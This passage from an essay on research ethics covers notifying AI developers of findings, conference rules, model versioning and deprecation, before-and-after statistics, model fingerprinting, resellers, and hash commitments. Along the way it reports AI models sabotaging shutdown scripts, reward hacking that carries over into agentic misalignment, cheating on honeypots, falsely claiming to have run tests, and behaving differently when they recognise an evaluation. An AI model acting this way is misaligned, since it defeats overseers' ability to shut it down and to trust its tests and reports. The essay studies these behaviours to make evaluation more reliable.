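These conferences hide authors' names from reviewers so that a famous laboratory gets no advantage. Researchers who notify a developer usually have to say who they are, and some reviewers work for developers. IEEE S&P's reviewers for 2027 include researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. If a developer passes the draft to an employee who is also reviewing the paper, the review is no longer anonymous.

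IEEE S&P and USENIX Security accept this risk and allow authors to notify vendors during review. IEEE S&P adds that talking to someone about the work does not necessarily create a conflict of interest, but that authors presenting it should not name the conference. The three researchers should therefore leave the conference's name out of their email to the developer.

IEEE S&P forbids authors to contact members of its programme committee about a submission. Researchers whose only contact at the developer sits on that committee have to send the draft to someone else there, even if only through a general mailbox.

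Details in the submitted text can also identify its authors, so IEEE S&P tells them to leave out full CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers of known vulnerabilities. A dated quotation from a developer's reply could identify them too if the developer has already discussed the finding in public. Authors can write "the developer replied" in the version for review and add the company's name and the dates once the conference accepts the paper.

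NeurIPS and IEEE S&P both require reviewers to keep submissions confidential, so review by a developer's employee does not count as notice to the developer. An engineer might review a paper about a serious fault in their company's model and be unable to warn the colleagues who could fix it.

### Preprints and slow decisions

Authors often post a preprint, a public version of a paper that has not passed review, on the day they submit it. NeurIPS, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security all permit this. At IEEE S&P, authors could post a preprint in the first week and still meet the disclosure deadline by telling the developer only at the rebuttal. Reviewers would probably object, since the conference also expects authors to avoid needless harm to users, but by then the public would have had the paper for weeks or months.

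Conferences restrict publicizing a paper more than posting it online. NeurIPS may treat "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review as a violation, and IEEE S&P asks authors not to advertise their results widely. These rules could discourage researchers from warning users about a model that deletes their files. IEEE S&P invites authors to ask the chairs for an exception in special circumstances, and the need to warn users would be a good reason to ask.

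Review can also take longer than a model version stays in use. Papers for the first cycle of USENIX Security '27 were due on 25 August 2026, and decisions were due 100 days later, on 3 December. OpenAI had replaced the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 6 August, so a paper about how ChatGPT behaved in July would have described a replaced version before review even began.

A rule like IEEE S&P's would fit badly with such a timetable. The rebuttal period in that USENIX cycle ended on 12 November. If authors had waited until then to notify OpenAI, they would have been reporting on a version removed from ChatGPT three months earlier. A deadline late in the review may be acceptable for a vulnerability that takes months to patch, but a developer can best check a finding about behaviour while it still runs the same model.

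Early notice also gives authors time to correct mistakes. USENIX fixes a paper's title a week before the submission deadline and freezes its data and code three days after it. In the second cycle for 2027, the title is fixed on 19 January, the paper is due on 26 January, and the data and code are frozen on 29 January. To give a developer two weeks to send corrections before the title is fixed, authors need to write to it by 5 January.

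Corrections that arrive later are harder to use. During the discussion period, NeurIPS lets authors describe new results in their replies to reviewers but doesn't let them revise the paper. IEEE S&P accepts new material in the rebuttal only if the reviewers asked for it. For its 2025 conference, ICML required authors who discovered a significant error before final publication to tell the chairs promptly and correct or withdraw the paper. Under such a rule, if the developer showed that a faulty script had produced half of the 14 edits, the three researchers would have to tell the chairs, even if the reviewers had already recommended acceptance.

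A conference can also make an embargo much longer. Researchers whose papers are accepted in the first cycle of USENIX Security '27 can ask to delay publication until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027, 209 days after the final version is due. USENIX does not limit these requests to unpatched vulnerabilities, so a developer could press researchers with a paper on model deception to make one. They have little reason to agree, because a long embargo on a propensity finding rarely helps users.

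### Findings that never reach a conference

Conferences don't check blog posts, threads on X such as Palisade's, or the findings that METR, AISI and Gray Swan publish on their own sites. These organisations may have careful internal rules, but no outside committee can reject their work for failing to notify the developer before publication.

Conference rules therefore come too late for some of the findings that attract the most attention. Newspapers may have covered the preprint before a reviewer asks whether the developer had a chance to comment. A strict rule could also lead more researchers to skip peer review. If NeurIPS required a month's notice for every claim about a named model, researchers in a hurry could post the claim on a website instead and lose only the prestige of a conference paper.

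### Whether conferences should require notice

Requiring authors to notify developers would make papers easier to compare. At present, when a paper does not mention notice, readers cannot tell whether the authors wrote to the developer, decided against it or never considered it. If all authors had to write, readers could also learn more from the absence of a reply, since it could no longer mean that nobody had asked.

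Requiring notice would probably also prevent some errors, such as the conflicting instructions in Palisade's first test. Students and other outsiders might benefit most. Developers can easily ignore an email from an unknown student, but the student could add that a major conference requires the notice and will publish the developer's answer. Developers might then have a reason to employ someone to read such emails.

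A rule requiring researchers to notify developers would be harder on students than on large organisations. A large organisation can assign someone to send drafts and chase replies, while a student may have to do it in the week before the deadline. Bruckner, who tested 165 models, would have had to write to every company behind them. The rule would therefore discourage the broad comparisons that customers find useful.

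Compulsory notice would also give developers some influence over papers they cannot now influence. A company could threaten legal action, ask for a delay that would make the paper miss the submission deadline, or persuade a nervous author to soften a sentence. Authors could keep the final decision, as METR does with courtesy drafts, but a student who hopes to work for the company may find it difficult to refuse its requests. An exception for hostile developers would help only if the chairs could judge claims of hostility quickly and in confidence.

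Authors might also comply without thinking. Several researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues warned that too much regulation could lead people to have language models write their ethics sections. Notifying developers could become just as meaningless if authors sent a link to a general mailbox an hour before the deadline and reported that the developer had not replied.

On balance, conferences should require authors to say whether they notified the developer, but should not require them to notify it. Authors who gave notice would also say when they did so, how the developer responded and whether it could change the text. Those who gave none would explain why. *ADVERSA* and Bruckner's study already contain such explanations, so this rule would have required nothing more of them. A researcher who feared a lawsuit could give that reason to the chairs alone.

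NeurIPS could add the question to the checklist that authors already complete. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, which would protect authors who had a good reason not to notify the developer. IEEE S&P could add the question to the ethics field of its submission form, where authors with nothing to report can write "None". Requiring an answer before authors can submit the form would also avoid the problem at USENIX Security in 2025, when many papers failed because they were missing a section.

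## When the model changes before the finding is published

Suppose the three researchers write to the developer on 1 March and publish on 15 March. On 20 March, a reader runs their code on the model named in the paper and sees no edited shutdown scripts in 100 runs. The researchers may have made a mistake, or the developer may have fixed the behaviour after reading the draft or changed the model for an unrelated reason. If the version the researchers tested is no longer available, the reader cannot find out which explanation is right.

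The model may change during any delay before publication. Notifying the developer adds to this risk because the developer then knows exactly which behaviour outsiders are about to check.

### How the evidence disappears

The easiest way to lose a finding is to test an alias, a model name that the developer can point to a different version at any time. After such a change, the name in the paper still works, so a reader who uses it gets ordinary answers from a different model, with no error message. *Unvalidated Trust*, for example, names its models so that others can reproduce the work, but identifies one only as "gpt-4o", and OpenAI has offered more than one dated version of GPT-4o. The paper does give its test dates, 20 August to 10 September 2025, and warns that the results are tied to that period and the settings used.

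Testing a snapshot, a fixed version with a date in its name, avoids the problem with aliases, but the developer can still change what surrounds the model. For example, the developer might use a new system prompt to instruct the agent never to touch shutdown scripts, or add a filter that blocks the edit. The reader would then see no edits, even though the model is the same, while a company that uses the model through another product might have neither protection.

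The interface can change too. In October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, from the latest version of its interface. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests that include the setting now fail. Nobody can use that version to repeat a test that depended on a low temperature.

Developers also retire snapshots, after which all requests to those snapshots fail. This is less misleading than a changed alias, because the reader knows that the model is gone. But if the developer disputes the finding after the snapshot is retired, only the developer can rerun the test.

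The last possibility, that the developer trains the model on the researchers' test, follows most directly from notice. The researchers send their 200 tasks and transcripts so that the developer can reproduce the result. An engineer adds them to the training examples for the next version, which learns how to respond to that message. By the time the paper is published, its test is a poor way to check its claim because the model has been trained on those tasks.

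Something similar can happen without any training on the prompts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that when the company finds a way a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of tests for that failure and tracks the results across versions. This is good practice, but a developer that repeatedly picks the candidate version that does best on a fixed test may end up with a model that does unusually well on that test.

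### Correction or drift

A developer that responds to the shutdown finding may make a general correction, so that the model accepts shutdown however the order arrives, or a narrow one that works for the reported message and little else. An engineer may make a narrow correction in good faith, by training on the 200 reported tasks and believing that the model will behave the same way on others. The face-analysis companies that improved on the one task auditors had measured may have made the same mistake.

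*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a model learned to cheat on its training rewards in coding tasks and then became misaligned in other ways. After its developers gave it further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat tests but was still misaligned in tasks where it worked as an agent.

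Behaviour can also drift, meaning that it gets better or worse as a side effect of an update made for other reasons. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A researcher who reported a problem between the two tests might have taken credit for an improvement, or blamed the developer for a decline, that had nothing to do with the report.

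### What a before-and-after test can show

Suppose the researchers ran 100 tasks before giving notice and counted 7 edits. On publication day they run the same tasks again and count none. If nothing had changed, each of the seven edits was equally likely to fall in either batch. The chance that all seven would fall in the first batch is about 0.7%, and the chance that all seven would fall in the second is the same. The total, 1.4%, is the two-sided *p*-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, and it is fairly good evidence that the rate fell.

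Seeing no edits in 100 runs is much weaker evidence that the rate fell to zero than that it fell at all. A model that edits the script in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of making no edits in 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰). The true rate could therefore be near 3%, in which case the developer has prevented only a little over half of the edits.

The table gives the same calculation for other counts. The last column shows the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible given the second batch (a one-sided 95% limit).

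| Edits before notice | Edits afterwards | Fisher *p* | The rate afterwards could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.014 | 3.0% |
| 5 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.059 | 3.0% |
| 7 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.17 | 6.2% |
| 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1 | 3.0% |
| 14 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0.0001 | 1.5% |

A drop from 1 edit in 100 runs to 0 in 100 does not show that the rate has fallen, because a single edit was equally likely to occur in either batch if the rate stayed the same. The rate could even have risen from the 1% that the researchers first measured to 3%. If the second batch of 100 has no edits, the first needs at least 6 for *p* to be below 0.05. A developer that wants to show a rate below 1% needs 299 runs without an edit, and nearly 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%.

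These figures are valid only if the runs are independent, and often they aren't. If all seven edits came from one of 20 office tasks, the researchers have learned little about the other 19. Kaplan deals with this by asking each question in six different wordings and treating the question, not the wording, as the unit of analysis.

The researchers can also mislead themselves by reporting their most striking result. Suppose they try 20 wordings 100 times each, and the model's true rate is 3% for every wording. There is a 47% chance that at least one wording produces 7 or more edits. If they report that wording and test it again later, the count will probably fall even though the model has not changed. To avoid this, they can rerun the chosen wording before writing to the developer and report the second count.

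Kaplan recommends a similar check, which he calls a null test. The tester compares two samples from the same unchanged model. If the counts differ by five, a difference of five after an update is unremarkable.

### Why the numbers do not identify the cause

A small *p*-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the fall from 7 to 0, but it does not show which other explanation is correct. The developer may have retrained the model, changed the system prompt or added a filter. The researchers may have updated their test software without noticing that it now handles the shutdown message differently.

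How much a model reasons before it answers can matter as much as its training. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. The same model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew when reasoning was switched off. Kaplan tested only two small models, and only in chat, so the effect may not hold for a large agent. Still, it is a good reason to record the reasoning setting, because a developer that changed the default could make a tendency seem to vanish without removing it.

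Rewording the test helps distinguish between the explanations. Suppose that before giving notice, the researchers ran each of four tests 100 times. The first used the original message, and the second gave the same warning in different words. In the third, the operator revoked the agent's login instead of shutting down the machine. The fourth measured an unrelated tendency, how often the model falsely claimed to have run a test. The table shows counts they might see after giving notice.

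| Test | Before notice | After a general correction | After a narrow correction | After drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Reworded message | 6 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Revoked login | 8 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| False claim about a test | 5 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

The most useful comparison is between the original message and a reworded one, tested on the same day. After the narrow correction, the model edits the script in none of 100 runs with the original message and 6 of 100 with the reworded one (*p* is about 0.03). A change that affected both wordings equally, such as a filter that blocks all edits to the script, cannot explain that gap. Something has changed the model's response to the reported wording specifically.

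In the drift column, only the rise in false claims from 5 to 16 is hard to attribute to chance (*p* is about 0.02). The developer had no report about false claims, so this suggests a wider update. The pattern is not proof, though, because a developer could have corrected the shutdown behaviour and made the model less honest in the same update.

The researchers should run the reworded tests before they give notice. If they run them afterwards and see 6 edits, they know that the problem persists. But if they see none, they cannot tell whether the developer corrected the behaviour or the model never misbehaved with that wording.

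### Models that recognise the test

Rewording cannot help much if the model recognises every version as a test. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. According to METR's *Notes*, recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart. They often notice that the environment looks fake or that the task is a honeypot, a set-up that tempts the model to misbehave. A later version could therefore pass the shutdown test because it is better at spotting tests, while behaving as before in a real office.

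*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment on Anthropic's Fable models. peralice added one line to a honeypot task, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. On most of the other honeypots, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated even without the line, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak scoring system. A researcher who had reported Fable 5.1 for cheating on the honeypots and then retested Fable 5.2 on them might have concluded that Anthropic had solved the problem. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice has since become less sure how to interpret it.

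Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of its coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions.

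The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. But OpenAI found that models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them. For a disputed finding, the most useful evidence would be the rate of misbehaviour in real use before and after the change, which usually only the developer can measure.

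### Two disputes from 2023

Researchers have had to deal with changing models since soon after ChatGPT appeared. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code, three days later. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) counted at least 100 papers whose results the withdrawal made harder to reproduce. As The Decoder pointed out, nobody could keep a private copy because OpenAI had never released the model for download.

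After criticism, OpenAI offered researchers access to Codex through an application form. AI Snake Oil objected that the company would decide who counted as a researcher and that access would last only for an unspecified "limited period of time". At the time, OpenAI kept snapshots of its newer models for only three months.

In the summer of 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) compared the March and June snapshots of two OpenAI models. In the paper's first version, GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

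Critics noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology (formerly AI Snake Oil), tested the same snapshots on 500 non-prime numbers. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", so the collapse in accuracy was largely a change in how the model guessed. The newsletter concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the original paper had no evidence of lost capability.

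Chen and colleagues revised the study on 1 August in response to critics, according to AI as Normal Technology. On a test of 500 primes and 500 other numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the later one. The two sides still reached different conclusions about the March version, probably in part because the critics had left out numbers with small factors, while the revised study included some that are obviously not prime, such as 16,450.

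The revision also gives a more convincing example of changed behaviour. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to reason step by step. Its answers averaged 638.3 characters in March but 3.9 in June, because by then it left out the reasoning and answered only yes or no. The critics reproduced this change too.

The critics were able to find the flaw within weeks because OpenAI still offered both snapshots and Chen and colleagues had released their data. If OpenAI had already withdrawn the March version, as it had withdrawn Codex, the critics could still have pointed out that every number in the test was prime. But they could not have shown how that version handled composite numbers, and the headline figure would have been much harder to correct.

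### How long developers keep old versions

Developers now give much longer warning before they retire a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding. Preview models may get only about two weeks. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, and often gives little more. On 30 September 2026, for example, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November.

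These periods are shorter than some of the notice periods researchers offer developers. Researchers who agreed on the day of that announcement to a 90-day embargo on a finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have published a month after the model was retired. With a preview model, even sending a courtesy draft two weeks before publication could use up all the remaining time. Researchers should therefore check the retirement date before they offer a notice period, and shorten the period if necessary.

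Retirement also affects findings that people still dispute. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI is due to shut down o3, the model that sabotaged the shutdown script in some of Palisade's tests. Some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by buying dedicated capacity, but a small research group is unlikely to afford that. Other companies' platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so researchers may find a model there after Anthropic has withdrawn it.

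Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says Anthropic retires models because keeping them publicly available is costly and complex. According to *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, the company has promised to keep, for as long as it exists, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model that sees significant use. This promise is valuable because old findings remain checkable in principle. But Anthropic decides who may check them, and it says only that it hopes to make past models public again at some point.

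### Checking whether it is still the same model

A researcher who suspects that a model has silently changed can check whether it is still the same model. Bruckner's fingerprint of one-word answers costs about 21 cents per model. A shorter version needs around 120 answers, but its error rate is 10.6% instead of 7.3%. The three researchers could take one fingerprint on the day they finish their tests and another on publication day.

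The full method would not settle whether a model had changed, however. Suppose it is used to check 100 models, of which 5 have been swapped for different ones. At the 7.3% error rate, it would flag about 7 unchanged models and 5 swapped ones, so most of the alarms would be false. Bruckner measured that error rate by comparing answers collected over the same period, which may make an unchanged model look steadier than it would after several weeks. An update to the same model may also be harder to detect than a swap to a different one.

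An unchanged fingerprint can also mislead. Bruckner left out refusals so that changes to a model's safety layer would not affect the result. That makes sense for identifying a model, but a researcher worried about a new filter needs to detect those changes. The method also doesn't work on models that always reason before they answer, which rules out some of the models people most want to test.

Providers don't always serve the same model under the same name. In 10 of the 34 cases where Bruckner compared two providers of the same model, their answers differed about as much as those of different models. He also cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that were statistically incompatible with the original's. Some of these differences may arise because providers use compressed versions of the model, which are cheaper to run, rather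 than substitute a different model.

### The resellers nobody warned

Some researchers use unofficial resellers because official access is expensive or unavailable in their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals. They then tested 24 model offerings from three popular resellers against the official versions. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint check, and another three differed substantially from the official model.

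The differences could easily ruin a study. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Measures of harmful output from the resellers' models were sometimes lower than for the official model and sometimes nearly twice as high. If the three researchers had bought access through a reseller, the edits to the script might have come from a different model, and the developer could truthfully reply that its own model never makes them.

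Zhang and colleagues told the official developers and the researchers whose papers were affected about their findings. They did not contact the resellers during the audit or the follow-up, because doing so "could have altered endpoint behavior or availability". A reseller that knew about the audit could have shut down, or served the genuine model until the audit ended. This concern is reasonable, since 4 of the 17 services had already disappeared by the time of writing. However, the resellers had no chance to explain, so Zhang and colleagues avoid accusing them of fraud and say that a fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it.

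The same reasoning applies to AI developers only up to a point. A developer could also change its model once it knows about a test, which is a good reason to finish every measurement before contacting the developer. Once the researchers have their results, they no longer need secrecy to protect their measurements, and the developer may have a correction to offer. The case for continued silence is stronger for an audit that lasts months. Zhang and colleagues warn that a service that passes once may swap the model later, so detecting a swap requires continued, unannounced testing.

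### What to do before giving notice

The three researchers need to take most of their precautions against a changing model before they notify the developer. They should test a dated snapshot if one exists. If the model is available only under an alias or inside an app, they can record the test dates and repeat part of the test on several days, which at least shows whether the behaviour was stable before they wrote to the developer.

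Researchers should keep complete logs, including runs in which nothing happened. Bruckner stored every response with the time, the provider, the model name reported by the service and the amount of text processed. For an agent test, the logs also need to include the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the test software and the state of the computer before and after each run. The developer can compare the logs with its own records, and other people can check them for scoring errors long after the model is no longer available. However, logs cannot prove that the researchers didn't invent the results.

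Replication by a second group is more convincing. Suppose a colleague at another university runs the same 200 tasks before the developer is notified and counts 11 edits. The developer can't then blame a faulty computer in one laboratory, and readers have two independent results even if nobody can repeat the test later. The second group should write its own scoring code, since otherwise it may copy the first group's mistakes. Replication takes money and time, and it increases the risk of a leak. If the researchers can take only one more precaution beyond a snapshot and good logs, replication is probably the best choice, because only it produces new evidence about the original model.

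Holding back some task variants takes less work. The researchers might send the developer 160 of their 200 tasks, which is enough to reproduce the behaviour, and keep 40 for a later test. Forty runs are too few to measure a small improvement, so they should run each held-back task several times. If they ran these tasks earlier to get a baseline, the prompts have already passed through the developer's servers and are not completely secret, although nobody has pointed them out.

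Holding tasks back can slow an honest developer that wants to make a general correction. The researchers can reduce this delay by describing the kinds of situation the hidden tasks cover without giving their wording.

### Proving that the evidence existed

A developer might suspect that the researchers wrote the held-back tasks after the update in order to make the new version fail. The researchers can answer this with a cryptographic commitment, which *Unvalidated Trust* also used. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code, or to make a second file with the same code.

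The three researchers would use it as follows:

1. They put the tasks, transcripts, scoring rules and held-back variants in one archive, together with a long random number.
2. They compute the archive's hash and include it in their email to the developer. They also post it somewhere public that records the date.
3. After publication, or once they have finished retesting, they release the archive.
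4. Anyone can compute its hash again. If it matches the one from March, the archive has not changed since then.

The random number matters if the hidden content is easy to guess. For example, if the researchers hashed only the number of edits in 200 runs, the developer could hash every number from 0 to 200 and see which one matched.

The hash reveals nothing useful about the finding, so the researchers can post it before they are ready to publish. If the material includes a dangerous prompt that they never intend to release, they should hash that file separately so that they can release the rest for others to check against its hash.

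A hash commitment proves only that a particular file existed by a particular date. The researchers could have faked the transcripts or deleted awkward runs before they computed the hash. They can partly guard against suspicion of deleted runs by committing to their test plan, including the number of runs, before they start. If the plan specifies 200 runs, readers can check that all 200 are in the archive. But no hash can show that the model produced the transcripts, so replication by a second group is stronger evidence.

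### Retained access

None of these precautions lets a sceptic try a new test on the old model, which requires continued access. Researchers can use the email that gives notice to ask the developer to keep the tested snapshot available, for instance until 90 days after publication. A developer that disputes the finding has some reason to agree, because its claim that the result came from a badly designed test is more credible if outsiders can check it.

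Giving the public access to every old version would be expensive. According to the post about Anthropic's promise, the company believes the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Giving only researchers access would need much less computing power, and a developer that has kept the weights could restore a retired model for a few weeks when a dispute arises. The developer should publish who can apply and how long a decision takes, to avoid repeating the problems of the Codex programme. An independent body could also choose the applicants, because a developer has an interest in refusing its critics.

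A developer may sometimes have a good reason to refuse everyone access to a model, as OpenAI plausibly did when it locked away the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In that case, the developer could run a fixed set of tests for outsiders and release the transcripts. That would be a weaker check, because outsiders would have to trust the developer to use the right model.

Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties, since anyone can save a copy and repeat the test years later. AI Snake Oil recommended such models for research after the Codex withdrawal. But a finding about an open model reveals little about another company's closed model. To learn how the model on their users' computers behaves, the three researchers have to test that model while the developer keeps it available.
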